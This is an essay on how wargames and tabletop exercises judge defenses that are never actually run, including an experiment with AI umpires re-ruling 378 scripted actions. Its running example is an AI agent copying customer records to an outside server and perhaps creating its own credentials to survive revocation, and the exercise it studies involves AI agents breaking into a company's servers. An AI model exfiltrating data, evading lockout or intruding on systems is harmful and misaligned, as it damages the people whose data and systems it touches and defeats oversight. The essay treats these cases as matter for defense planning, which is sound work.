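# How exercises judge defenses they cannot run, and how often they misjudge them

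## What it means to judge a defense that is not run

Armies, governments and companies hold exercises to practice for events they cannot stage or would rather not, such as a war, a cyberattack or an AI system going wrong. The participants say what they would do, or do part of it, and an umpire then decides what their actions achieve. The umpire can be a person, a panel, a rule book or an AI system. This process is called adjudication, and each decision on one action is a ruling.

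Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, the credentials to log in to the customer database. In an exercise, the staff learn that the agent has begun copying records to an outside server. The head of security says the company will revoke the agent's credentials within ten minutes, but nobody actually revokes them. The facilitator, who is leading the discussion, must decide whether the copying stops, and that depends on things nobody in the room has observed. Someone has to notice the alarm and have the authority to act on it. Some systems keep existing sessions open after credentials are revoked. The agent may have created a second set of credentials for itself, or ten minutes may be long enough to copy all the valuable records. If the facilitator decides that revocation stops the copying, the discussion moves on, and the report on the exercise will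 probably list revocation among the things that worked.

Revocation in this example is a judged defense because a ruling sets its effect. If an engineer had revoked real credentials while a test program tried to keep copying, revocation would have been a run defense, and everyone could have watched what happened.

### Kinds of exercise, and who takes part

McHugh (1966), in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a textbook for the US Naval War College, reserved the term "war game" for conflicts in which every force, weapon and interaction is imaginary. Field maneuvers, which soldiers sometimes call war games, use at least some real forces. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* emphasizes people who make decisions and have to respond to the consequences. It distinguishes wargaming from an exercise in the narrow military sense, where evaluators assess how well participants follow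 their plans and procedures. In ordinary use, "exercise" covers both, along with several other things.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without operating real systems. The most similar military exercise is the seminar wargame, which OPAnalytics, a Canadian wargaming site, compares to a game with no written rules. A field exercise moves real people and equipment but stops short of real harm. In the US Army's maneuvers of 1941, for instance, real tanks drove across the countryside while umpires decided which ones the other side had destroyed. A red-team event is an organized attempt by people or programs acting as attackers to make a system fail. In a live test, staff operate the defense itself against an attack and measure the result.

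| Kind of event | What people operate | What the umpire decides | The credential example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Nothing; the players only make decisions | Every outcome | One team plays the agent, another revokes, the umpire rules |
| Tabletop exercise | Nothing; staff talk through their plan | Every outcome, often without announcing it as a ruling | The facilitator accepts or rejects "within ten minutes" |
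| Field exercise | People, equipment, communications | Hits, losses and damage | Staff really find the engineer on duty; the umpire decides whether the lockout holds |
| Red-team event | The attack, and whichever defenses the organizers leave on | What counts as a success, and what the missing defenses would have done | Attackers steer a real agent; the organizers decide whether revocation would have stopped it |
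| Live test | The attack and the defense | Little, apart from how closely the test resembles the real thing | An engineer revokes real credentials and counts the records that got out |

A company can run some events and judge others, or it can run part of an event and judge the rest. For example, it could run the alarm and the phone calls on a given afternoon and judge only the revocation.

By convention, Blue defends, Red attacks, and White runs and umpires the exercise. The Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook*, by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, also puts under White the higher headquarters, subordinate units and experts that a game needs but does not seat as players. In a company tabletop, White therefore plays the cloud provider, the police and the regulator, and usually the attacker too. McHugh describes one-sided military games like this, in which the control staff play the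 enemy to teach rather than to win. The facilitator in the credential example thus decides both how hard the agent tries and whether the defense stops it.

Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whose work Epstein discusses in *Thumb on the scale* (2026), sees the umpire as the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the world that everyone else reacts to. He rejects McHugh's view of the control staff as an "all-seeing, all-knowing, strictly impartial deity".

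### Why defenses go unrun

Cost is the oldest reason. Gaming lets people experiment, McHugh wrote, with forces too remote, too costly or too complicated to mobilize. Danger comes next: Allied Command Transformation counts it as a benefit of wargames that players can take risks without endangering lives or disrupting operations. Revoking a working agent's credentials at noon on a weekday stops whatever business the agent was doing, and the company may discover that three other systems used the same key. (That would be worth knowing, but few managers want to learn it that way.)

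Secrecy can keep a defense from being run and also leave the umpire with less information for judging it. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) report in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* that one series of Naval War College games runs at the Secret level, although material at higher classifications may describe the enemy's capabilities more accurately. A company has the same problem when a vendor will not explain how its detection product works. Other defenses depend on outside parties who are not taking part in the exercise, such as a cloud provider that holds the logs, and some defenses do not exist yet. The US Army's future-concepts staff told the same forum that their players fight with a force structure that is still years away.

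Some of these reasons for not running a defense are stronger than others. Using a test copy of the database can avoid most of the disruption and danger of revoking credentials, and the cloud provider may join the exercise if someone calls. A ruling is the only option only when nobody has built the system.

### Rigid, free and semi-rigid rulings

Umpires have long disagreed about how far rules should bind them. In 1824 Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Prussian Guard Artillery produced what McHugh, with most historians, regards as the first true wargame. It used accurate maps, moves that each represented two minutes, and dice and written rules to settle combat. The casualty rates seem to have come from theory, not experience. Over the next decades the game, by then widely known as Kriegsspiel, grew to cover larger operations and gained more rules. The wars of 1866 and 1870–71 supplied figures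 from real fighting, but officers who had seen battle in them had little patience with tables. The rules were slow to use, few officers wanted to learn them, and the army was short of umpires. In 1875 Wilhelm Meckel, an instructor at the war school in Hanover, proposed freeing the game's director from some of the rules while keeping those for the effects of fire. A year later General von Verdy du Vernois published a method without rules, loss tables or dice. Both traditions survive, and modern manuals call them rigid and free adjudication, with semi-rigid in between. Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues compare rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show.

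McHugh illustrates free, rigid and semi-rigid adjudication with a single torpedo shot. A submarine commander maneuvers skillfully into position and fires at a destroyer. Under free adjudication, the umpire, perhaps an old submariner, admires the approach and rules a hit. Under rigid adjudication, the umpire finds an 80 percent chance of a hit in the data, uses a chance device, and gets a miss. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the director may let the miss stand, or may overrule it because the commander did a good job or because the game will be better if the destroyer sinks. McHugh reports both reasons without disapproval, though neither has much to do with whether the torpedo would have hit.

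Rigid adjudication has the advantage of treating the same action the same way whoever the umpire is. Its weakness is that it depends on numbers, which McHugh says come from past engagements, tests, experiments and exercises. There were plenty of those for torpedoes, but there may be none for credentials. Professional Wargaming's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides by Tom Mouat of the UK Defence Academy, classes cyber operations with politics and morale as "unmeasurable" engagements, where human nature or a lack of data matters more than calculation. A designer who writes a table anyway has to guess. OPAnalytics' *Adjudication*, notes for a wargaming course, points out that strength ratings for military units only move the need for good judgment from the umpire to the designer, and the same is true of such a table. In the game that Epstein studied, the rigid rule starts from the odds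 of success that the player claims. Applied to the ten-minute promise, such a rule would apply a formula to the head of security's own confidence.

Free adjudication can handle events that the rules don't cover, and Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, adds that a referee can describe success or failure in terms that mean more to players than a count of losses. McHugh calls free adjudication quick and simple, while Turnitsa calls it slow and laborious. The size of the game probably explains the difference. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's wargames, told the 2022 forum that players in one large game submitted an average of 683 orders a move. On a typical schedule of two moves a day, umpires have about two hours for each move. Rigid adjudication also varies in speed. Before the Second World War, evaluating three minutes of a tactical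 naval game by hand often took more than thirty minutes, while the Navy's electronic simulator of the 1960s returned the damage in about a second.

The more serious problem with free rulings is that they depend on the experts' personal experience. Pellegrino argued that an expert's judgment is also a set of rules, but an internal one that is built from this experience and differs from person to person. Sometimes nobody has the relevant experience. Officers who have served in peacetime are ruling on a war that none of them has fought, and Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really say how to repel twenty bombers at sea. Presumably, few security staff have had to shut out an AI agent that was working against them.

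Semi-rigid adjudication keeps the table but lets the umpire correct a result that looks absurd. This takes time, since the staff must both apply the rules and review the results, and it can let bias affect the outcome. McHugh's example is the Japanese gaming before the Battle of Midway in 1942, where umpires sometimes replaced results reached under the rules with new ones, always in Japan's favor. That pattern is evidence of bias toward Japan, but it does not show which of the original results were correct. Japan's defeat does not show this either, because one battle does not test each earlier ruling.

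Umpires also differ in whether they rule in front of the players. In closed adjudication, they decide among themselves and send back the result. In open adjudication, both sides are present, and Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues describe the players themselves settling the outcome in something like a facilitated discussion. In a matrix game, which is a more formal version, players argue for and against an action's success, a referee turns the arguments into a probability, and a dice roll determines the outcome. Everyone hears the reasoning, which Jeremy Sepinsky of the research organization CNA told the forum is a main advantage of the matrix style, but the process takes up everyone's time. Closed rulings keep the players' interests out of the decision, but they give players little explanation, and Pellegrino reported that players are usually unhappy with what they get.

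A company tabletop is open almost by nature, so the head of security is in the room when the facilitator rules on whether the defense they promised would work. The presence of a senior person can influence that ruling, and Mouat's slides list "Senior Officer Present" as an adjudication method.

### A forecast whose outcome nobody sees

An umpire who rules that the revocation works is predicting that the copying would stop if the company carried out the revocation on a given day against a given agent. Unlike a weather forecaster, the umpire never finds out whether the prediction was right, because the company never carries out the action.

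Many wargamers would object to calling a ruling a forecast. Participants at the 2022 forum agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes, not predictive ones, so that players have something sensible to react to. Allied Command Transformation likewise warns that wargames are not predictive and are not, by themselves, tools for validating anything. Plausibility is enough for training, since staff still get useful practice at what comes next even if the facilitator wrongly rules that the revocation failed. But it is no longer enough once somebody writes "revocation contained the incident" in a report to the board, because the board will read the ruling as a forecast whatever the facilitator meant.

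Judges can wrongly rule that a defense would work (false credit) or that it would fail (false denial). False denial wastes money on a replacement or leads the company to drop something useful, though the engineers may protest and show that their system works. False credit is probably harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to recheck a defense that has just passed.

An umpire who rolls dice can get many single shots wrong even with the correct odds. Suppose McHugh's 80 percent is exactly correct. The real torpedo and the umpire's dice are independent, so they disagree whenever one hits and the other misses, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. An umpire who always ruled a hit would be wrong about only 20 percent of shots, but would credit a hundred torpedoes with a hundred hits instead of about eighty, a total that dice would get roughly right. One ruling is therefore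 weak evidence of an umpire's quality, and a fair check needs either many rulings or the odds behind them. Umpires commonly rule in words, which makes those odds harder to recover. Professional Wargaming has the umpire ask a player who says that something will "definitely" happen for a percentage, and notes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 percent chance.

Replaying the disputed moment does not solve this, because even a perfect replay would produce only a second ruling. OPAnalytics lists further obstacles: software that cannot return to an earlier point, players who cannot forget what happened the first time or who become more cautious, analysts who lose track of which branch they are recording, and a schedule with no spare time.

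Whether umpires agree, whether they favor one side, and whether they are right are separate questions, though discussions of umpiring tend to confuse them. Suppose that umpires must rule on 100 defenses, 60 of which would work. One umpire credits 60, but 20 of those would fail, and 20 of the 40 rejected would work. The total is correct and the errors favor neither side, yet 40 rulings are wrong. A second umpire who learned from the same manual might make the same 40 errors, and the two would then agree completely.

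Each question needs its own evidence. To measure agreement, someone only has to rule on the same actions again. When the same umpire does this, the share of outcomes that change is the repeat disagreement. Epstein put it at 3 to 6 percent for AI umpires under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 percent under free adjudication. Lean shows up when errors or overrides mostly favor one side, as they did in the wargaming before Midway. To test who is right, Epstein proposes having two experienced wargamers rule on 40 of the same actions without seeing the AI rulings, and calls this the only test of correctness. It would be worth doing, but the wargamers would also be forecasting, so strictly speaking it would measure agreement. Finding out whether ten minutes is fast enough requires revoking the credentials and measuring what got out.

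## How much the result depends on who rules

It is easy to have an AI umpire rule twice on the same action. Epstein, the founder of a consultancy that runs tabletop exercises, took 378 actions from one of its published exercises and had several umpires rule on them again with the same die rolls. He found no earlier study that compared umpires' rulings with their own repeat rulings in this way. Nobody knows which actions would have worked, so all his figures measure disagreement between rulings, not error.

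### The same actions and the same dice

The exercise concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, act on what the investigators can prove afterwards. Each game has six one-month turns. The exercise has three versions, which differ in the evidence the roles accept about the agents' intentions. Epstein used three sets of die rolls for each version, making nine games of 42 actions each. A fixed script supplies the actions, so no player reacts to a ruling.

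Each action comes with the player's estimate of its chance of success and a list of arguments for and against it. The umpire sets a difficulty and a bonus, which can be negative. The action succeeds if the roll of a twenty-sided die plus the bonus reaches the difficulty. In the published exercise a rule book set both numbers. If the player states a chance of p percent, the difficulty is

round((100 − p) / 5) + 1

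and the bonus is the number of arguments for minus the number against, up to three either way, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

Suppose the head of security gives the ten-minute revocation a 60 percent chance, with three arguments for it and one against. The difficulty is 40/5 + 1, or 9, and the bonus is 2. Epstein's worked example uses the same numbers. With a die roll of 10, the total is 12, which beats 9, so the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the action and roll from his example to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it choose the difficulty and bonus. It set a difficulty of 12 with no bonus, so the roll of 10 failed.

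Under the rule book, any roll of 7 or more would have succeeded, which is a 70 percent chance. Under Gemini's numbers, a roll had to be at least 12, which is a 45 percent chance. The outcomes differ only for rolls from 7 to 11, which come up a quarter of the time. Two umpires can therefore disagree about the odds of many actions and still get the same outcomes from the dice.

Epstein compared the rule book with three other ways of ruling. Under semi-rigid adjudication, an AI umpire had to give a reason for any change to the rule book's numbers. Under free adjudication, it treated the player's odds as one more claim. The umpire received the same information under both. For these two methods he used Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The third was a panel of Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6, whose members ruled freely without seeing each other's answers.

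The panel's rulings depended on how Epstein combined the members' answers. On one action, the four members set difficulties of 11, 12, 14 and 17. The members who chose 11 and 17 gave the action the same 65 percent chance, because the first also gave a bonus of 3 and the second a bonus of 9. The other two members' numbers came to 50 and 75 percent. Epstein had first taken the median difficulty and the median bonus separately, which can pair numbers that no member chose. Taking the median of the odds instead changed the panel's ruling on 307 of the 378 actions.

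The script stayed fixed even where a new ruling would have led real players to act differently. Otherwise the players would soon have faced different situations, and nobody could have traced a difference in the fifth month back to the umpire. The experiment therefore shows how single rulings change, but not how a whole game would have gone.

### When the same umpire rules twice

Both AI systems changed more of their rulings on a second run under free adjudication than under semi-rigid adjudication. When Opus ruled freely on the same actions again, about 60 of the 378 outcomes changed, or 15.9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent under semi-rigid adjudication. For Gemini, the figures were 13.5 percent and 6.1 percent. AI systems generate their answers partly at random, so a second run can differ from the first even with the same instructions.

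| Umpire | Successes out of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rule book's | Mean odds of success | Repeat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule book | 271 | – | 0.743 | 0, since the rules are fixed |
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 in an agent session | 258 | 19 | 0.691 | 2.9% |
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 by plain request | 265 | 20 | 0.714 | Not measured |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 279 | 18 | 0.753 | 6.1% |
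| Free, Opus 5 in an agent session | 280 | 47 | 0.745 | 15.9% |
| Free, Opus 5 by plain request | 287 | 38 | 0.770 | Not measured |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 251 | 44 | 0.672 | 13.5% |
| Panel of four | 279 | 40 | 0.754 | Not measured |

(An agent session adds its own instructions and tools to the umpire's prompt. A plain request contains only the prompt.)

Semi-rigid umpires, which start from the rule book's difficulty number, varied less than free umpires, as Epstein expected. The difference was 13 points for Opus and 7.4 for Gemini, and free adjudication did not vary less in any of the nine games. Simply copying the rule book does not explain the result, because Opus was steadier than Gemini even though it kept the rule book's difficulty on only 16 percent of its rulings, compared with Gemini's 93 percent. Perhaps Opus made similar adjustments each time because it started from the same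 number.

Replacing Opus with Gemini as umpire changed 7.7 percent of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 17.5 percent under free adjudication. Epstein subtracts the average rate at which each model disagrees with itself when it rules again, because two umpires with identical habits would disagree about that often. That leaves about 3 percentage points under either method, a difference too small for nine games to confirm. A company that lets an AI system rule freely would therefore see nearly as many outcomes change by asking the same system again as by asking a competitor's.

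These percentages are rough. The nine games reuse much of the same text, so the 378 actions are not independent. The repeat runs came six weeks after the originals, and the providers could have altered their systems in between. Epstein also left the randomness settings at the providers' defaults, and an umpire with less random settings might rule more consistently.

### Forty changed outcomes and eight more successes

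The panel's total of 279 successes, or 74 percent of the actions, was close to the rule book's 271, or 72 percent. But 40 outcomes changed. Twenty-four failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so most of the changes canceled out in the total.

If the 378 actions were defenses in a company's plan, the board would see almost the same success rate under either umpire, but a different list of defenses to repair. A company that checks only whether its umpire's success rate looks reasonable would miss that difference. Some of the 40 changes are presumably noise, but Epstein did not run the panel twice, so the number is unknown. The single AI umpires that ruled freely differed from the rule book on about 12 percent of outcomes, and noise accounts for a little over half of that.

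An analysis of the odds found similar results. Epstein compared the odds that Opus and Gemini gave under both semi-rigid and free adjudication. The action itself explained 34 percent of the variation, the choice of AI system 1 percent and the method 0.2 percent. The combination of method and system explained another 5.6 percent, and the remaining 59 percent was unexplained. Neither the method nor the system made rulings much more generous on average, though both affected which actions succeeded.

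All the umpires gave higher odds than the players, whose stated odds averaged 0.585. The AI umpires' averages ran from 0.67 to 0.77, and the rule book's was 0.743. The rule book's average is higher than the players' because it gives a bonus for arguments. Without the bonus, a stated 60 percent gives a difficulty of 9, which 12 of the die's 20 faces meet, so the formula returns the player's own odds. Each net argument in favor adds another face, or five percentage points. The head of security in the example claimed 60 percent and got 70 for listing more reasons for success than for failure. These higher odds aren't necessarily lenient, because the script's odds may have been too low, and nobody has checked them against real outcomes.

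Epstein claims no accuracy for any umpire, but disagreement between runs can be used to set a minimum error rate. If each action had true odds, every die roll would have one correct outcome, so when two runs gave different outcomes for an action, one of them would be wrong. The two runs' error rates would then add up to at least the share of outcomes that changed. For Opus under free adjudication, the average error rate would be at least 8 percent, with no upper limit set by this reasoning.

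Running an AI umpire many times and averaging the results removes only some of its errors. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares a biased AI model to a scale with the butcher's thumb on it, which reads heavy however many times the customer weighs the steak. Averaging would help with the 16 percent of outcomes that change from run to run, but not with a mistake the system makes every time, such as assuming that revoking credentials also closes open sessions.

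### Umpires that were never unsure

A good umpire would at least know which rulings were doubtful. Epstein tested two possible warning signs, and neither worked.

Panel members could answer "not sure", an option taken from Tom Mouat's voting methods for matrix games, in which the number of "not sure" votes shows how important and how divisive a result is. The experiment counted a ruling as "not sure" if its stated confidence was below 0.4, but none of the 1,511 panel rulings fell below 0.56, and the average was 0.76. Umpires might use the option more if they had to consider it explicitly, but Epstein could not tell whether their doubts would be real or only an attempt to follow the instruction.

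People are also prone to overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found widespread overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, the kind of people who often play in wargames and advise their umpires. Two minutes of training reduced it significantly. Overconfidence is a form of error, because measuring it means comparing people's certainty with the right answers. The officials were not ruling on exercise actions, so the result applies to umpires only by analogy. The study also notes that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data that would reveal such biases.

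The other possible warning sign was the spread between the panel's highest and lowest odds. Epstein had predicted that a wide spread would mark hard cases, where the outcome was more likely to change. Mouat recommends recording the spread when people estimate the odds, because the disagreement is itself informative. In the experiment, the panel's outcome differed from the rule book's on 9.1 percent of actions with a narrow spread, 10.9 percent with a medium one and 10.5 percent with a wide one. The correlation was 0.02, practically zero.

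The test compared the panel with the rule book, so it shows only that the spread did not predict where the two would differ. The spread might still predict which rulings the panel would change on a second run, but nobody has rerun the panel to check. Separately, Epstein removed one panel member at a time and recalculated the median. This changed 3.8 percent of outcomes, and no single member mattered much more than the others.

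### Counting the rulings behind a finding

People who read about an exercise usually see its conclusions but not its rulings. Epstein traced each of the published exercise's four main findings to the events that produced it, and then to the rulings behind those events. Before changing any ruling, he checked that his method reproduced all nine games as originally recorded.

In all nine games under the rule book, the players adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents. Adoption depended on a resource that built up over the game until it crossed a threshold, and 190 of the 378 rulings contributed to that resource. The players also adopted the condition in all nine games in every AI umpire's first run. In one repeat run, with Gemini ruling freely, they adopted it in eight.

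Another finding was that the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work. Whether they did so depended on one action succeeding, and that action came up for a ruling only 15 times in the nine games. The agents resumed the work in six games under the rule book, in seven or eight under three of the AI umpires, and in all nine under the panel. All the changes were increases, so the published figure looked conservative. But in repeat runs under semi-rigid adjudication, Gemini's count fell from eight games to six, while Opus's rose from six to seven.

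Epstein concludes that anyone reading such a finding should first count the rulings it rests on, though he offers this rule as a hypothesis because he had only four findings to compare. The advice is good, and easy to follow if the organizers keep a log, but the count is only a rough guide. A third finding rested on 11 rulings and changed less than the one that rested on 15. How close each ruling was and how near the total came to a threshold also matter.

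A company can apply the same check to its own exercises. A report's conclusion that the company contained the incident in all three scenarios may rest on three rulings that revocation worked. If one facilitator made all three rulings based on one belief about how the login system behaves, they are hardly three separate pieces of evidence. Epstein includes the count among the items he wants evaluators to publish about how they ruled.

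### Disputes between human umpires

No controlled study appears to have had several human umpires rule separately on the same wargame actions. Organizers rarely repeat a wargame from the same starting position, and in a large game the umpires barely have time to rule once. In the Naval War College game with 683 orders a move, sorting the orders can take a third of the two hours available, according to Burns and colleagues' account of the 2022 forum. One person working alone would then have about seven seconds for each order. The college divides the work among a group, but that still leaves little time for anyone to make a second, independent ruling.

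The evidence on human umpires therefore comes mostly from practitioners' accounts. At the forum, Pete Pellegrino spoke of "SME-on-SME violence" in these games, where both the players and the umpires are subject-matter experts (SMEs). The two groups usually don't meet. The players receive a report of what happened, compare it with what they expected, and conclude that the umpires don't know what they are doing. Some then lose interest in the game.

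Pellegrino blames these disputes partly on the experts' different internal rules. But the umpires also see the orders from both sides, while each group of players sees only its own part of the battle, so a player who protests that an attack should have succeeded may not know what the enemy did. Only disputes that come from different experience show that the result depends on who rules, and Burns and colleagues give no figures that separate these from disputes that come from different information.

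Umpires also argue among themselves, which Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA presented as a strength. In the debate-style adjudication he described, experts contribute what they know, challenge each other and compromise on a plausible outcome. Sepinsky has more confidence in the result when there are more experts and they know the subject better, though he acknowledged that Pellegrino's talk might cast doubt on this. But compromise hides how much the experts disagreed. If two of them begin at 20 and 80 percent and settle on 50, the record looks the same as if both had said 50 from the start.

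Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a set of slides from the British defense ministry's research laboratory, warns that an umpire's knowledge and worldview can bias rulings, consciously or not. Asking the whole group for odds instead may reinforce groupthink. Mouat's procedure, in which everyone chooses odds independently and reveals them at the same time, is meant to limit this. Dstl adds that poor records make it hard for analysts to work out later how much an outcome depended on one assumption.

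### How well evaluators agree about what they saw

The closest figures for human judges come from studies of evaluators, who watch an exercise and score the participants. This research is sparse and mostly in medicine and emergency planning. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a review of studies on how to run and assess such exercises, found only 15 that met its criteria.

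Amy Kaji and a colleague tested a 200-item scoring tool at a hospital disaster drill in Los Angeles in 2005. The items covered how hospitals handled command, triage, treatment and decontamination. *Studies evaluate hospital disaster drill tools*, a summary from the US health research agency that helped fund the work, reports that the items were consistent with one another but that scores varied widely between pairs of observers. The researchers thought the observers might have lacked training or known too little about disasters, or that some items might have been ambiguous.

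Agreement can be much better when evaluators have training and a specific checklist. In *Ambulance Nurses' Competence and Perception of Competence in Prehospital Trauma Care*, two emergency workers trained on the scoring tools watched 14 recorded simulations separately and differed on only 5 of 98 items. Experience is not always necessary, since *Successful implementation of a rater training program for medical students* reports good agreement when students scored simulated pediatric emergencies after training. It also mentions an earlier study in which trained students agreed only moderately with experienced evaluators because the students were more lenient.

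Agreement on broader qualities, such as teamwork, depends partly on the scoring tool. In *Assessing Team Performance*, two evaluators scored 18 simulations in an emergency department with three different tools, and the correlations between their scores were 0.46, 0.68 and 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell together perfectly. Nearly all the teams scored close to the maximum, which left little variation for measuring a correlation. One evaluator also gave higher average scores on all three tools. The correlations don't reflect that difference, because two evaluators' scores can rise and fall together even if one evaluator always scores higher.

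Of these studies, only *Serious Illness Conversation–Evaluation Exercise* compares evaluators with themselves. Its evaluators scored how medical trainees talked with seriously ill patients, and later scored the same trainees again. Reliability, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 for individual parts of the score and was 0.80 for the total. As with the panel's rulings, the total was more stable than its parts, probably because some of the changes canceled out. These figures cannot be converted into repeat disagreement, which counts changed outcomes, so they do not show whether people are more consistent than AI umpires.

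Evidence from cyber exercises is scarcer still. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) had three people classify emails that student teams had written during tabletop exercises. They classified each email by how much thought it demanded of its recipient, from a simple acknowledgment to drafting a public statement. Their overall agreement was 0.64, which many researchers consider acceptable, on the kappa scale, where 0 means people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. But they did not judge whether the teams' defenses would have worked.

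*Inter-Agency Communication and Operations Capabilities during a Hospital Functional Exercise* (2010) found moderate to good agreement between the scores hospital staff gave their own performance and the scores external evaluators gave them. The exercise involved 154 staff from nine Massachusetts hospitals.

All these evaluators were scoring actions people had actually taken. They could see whether a nurse checked the patient's breathing, or read the email a team had sent. A facilitator who rules on a revocation that nobody carried out also has to imagine how the login system and the AI agent would have behaved. Two facilitators could easily imagine different behavior, so they may well agree less often than evaluators who watched the same recording.

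## How rule books and sponsors tilt rulings

Repeating an exercise does not remove a bias that all its umpires share. Such a bias can come from a written rule that favors one side, or from pressure by people who pay for the exercise or outrank its staff.

### The umpire as a player

In a talk to a 2011 wargaming conference, and again in a 2013 article, Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College argued that the umpire is the dominant player. When umpires rule on a tank battle, physics and the statistics of past fighting limit the possible outcomes, and umpires only have to pick one, often by rolling dice. Nobody has such statistics for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because nobody has fought one, so the umpire must decide what could happen before deciding what did. The umpire also decides what each side learns about the result, which influences the players' next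 moves.

Downes-Martin doubts that umpires are equipped for this. On a new problem they know as little as the players do, and if their expert advisers know more, he asks why the advisers are not the players. He cites research in which people in the lowest quarter for ability placed themselves in the second-highest quarter, and other work suggesting that experienced people overestimate their control over events. He also borrows three conditions that the physicist David Goodstein found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. Downes-Martin thinks all three are likely when senior people play and umpire a game about an important new problem.

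This argument relies on how people behave in other settings, not on measurements of rulings. It also doesn't show which way umpires will err, since an overconfident umpire can be just as sure that a defense will fail as that it will work. Downes-Martin goes too far in calling umpires unskilled "by definition" at new problems, because new problems usually have familiar parts. For example, a facilitator may never have seen an AI agent resist being locked out, but an engineer can find out whether the login system closes open sessions.

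Downes-Martin's remedy is to have analysts study the umpires' decisions and beliefs as well as the players'. In a 2009 nuclear wargame at the college, analysts compared the messages each side meant to send with those its opponent received. They did not collect the same information from the umpires, though he says they easily could have.

### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) describes pressure on a game's director from the director's own superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor who commissioned the game. He once watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative order changes midway through a major game, over the director's objections. The analysts lost information that the sponsor needed and could not compare events before and after the change. In another case, a retired three-star officer leading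 a team redesigned the game during play. These are first-hand accounts, but they concern the design of games, and Downes-Martin does not report which side gained. They are evidence that people of higher rank can override a game's staff, but not that doing so makes defenses look better.

Rubel (2006), who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department when he wrote *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes a tilt toward Blue in the college's Global War Game of 2000. The scenario put Blue on the brink of a war in which it would suffer catastrophic casualties unless it acted fast. A few experts on the control staff played Blue's national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, which let Blue strike first and win overwhelmingly. The organizers concluded that computer networks that speed up command were very valuable. Rubel thinks the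 leadership's behavior was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

The control staff in that game tilted the result by playing a role that few readers of the final report would think of as umpiring, so nobody had to overrule a die roll. In a company exercise, a facilitator who plays the chief executive and instantly approves shutting out the AI agent has the same influence.

Umpires in a free game may begin with the outcome. Rubel explains that the control staff sometimes need a certain situation at a certain point in the game, so they work out which losses and movements could plausibly have led to it. This can make for good teaching, but if a ship sinks because the next move requires a gap in the fleet, the players learn nothing about the ship's defenses. Rubel concludes that freely umpired games can reveal defects in a plan but cannot show who would win.

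Bias can also come from assumptions that nobody tracks. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a catalog of how military games fail, warns that umpires who do not understand a model's limits may trust its results too much. Designers may also reuse a model outside the conditions it was built for. A simple model of air combat might supply losses well enough for a game about logistics but mislead everyone in a game about air combat. A company could make the same mistake by taking a ten-minute target from a staffing plan and treating it as a fact in an exercise. The paper also discusses deliberate tilts, including sponsors' hidden agendas and games that support only one outcome, which break when somebody plays to win.

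*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a 17-member working group, recommends making sure that Blue can lose. It also recommends keeping sponsors and other interested parties from playing Blue or umpiring, and having them play Red instead. Yet its list of good practices includes basing rulings on written rules that the sponsor has approved. A sponsor who approves the rules influences every ruling that follows from them, even if someone else is the umpire.

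### The Army's umpire manual of 1941

The US Army's 1941 maneuvers in Louisiana and the Carolinas included the largest field exercises in the country's history. The Army's *Umpire Manual* (1941) contained the umpires' instructions. When two forces came close, the umpires on both sides raised white flags to halt the troops. They then met, compared the forces, and ruled that one side could advance or that neither could.

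Umpires judged infantry attacks mostly by arithmetic. A rifle counted as 1 point of fire power, an automatic rifle as 3 and a heavy machine gun as 10. Weapons firing at long range counted for half or nothing, and artillery fire on a unit halved its points. Attackers could advance only if they had at least twice the defenders' points, and umpires were generally to insist on three or four times the defenders' points. If the defenders had good cover and a clear field of fire, umpires were not to hesitate to demand five times as many or more.

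Suppose 20 riflemen and three heavy machine guns hold a ridge, which gives them 50 points. A hundred riflemen attacking at close range have only the minimum superiority of two to one, and an umpire who followed the general advice would stop them. At 800 yards, rifles count for half but machine guns keep their full value, so the attackers fall to 50 points and the defenders to 40, a ratio of 1.25 to one and far too little to advance. If artillery shells the ridge during the close-range attack, the defenders drop to 25 points and the attackers have a superiority of four to one.

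The Army required attackers to have a large superiority because, according to its manual, "the tendency is to favor the attacker." Umpires tended to let attackers advance with only a small superiority, although war experience had shown that a determined and well-placed defender could stop a much stronger force. They also tended to impose losses that were "grossly excessive" compared with those in war. The manual therefore gave 15 percent as an extreme loss for an infantry regiment in a day of severe combat. If the umpires' votes were tied, the decision went against the stronger force, which would usually be the attacker because a weaker attacker had no claim to advance.

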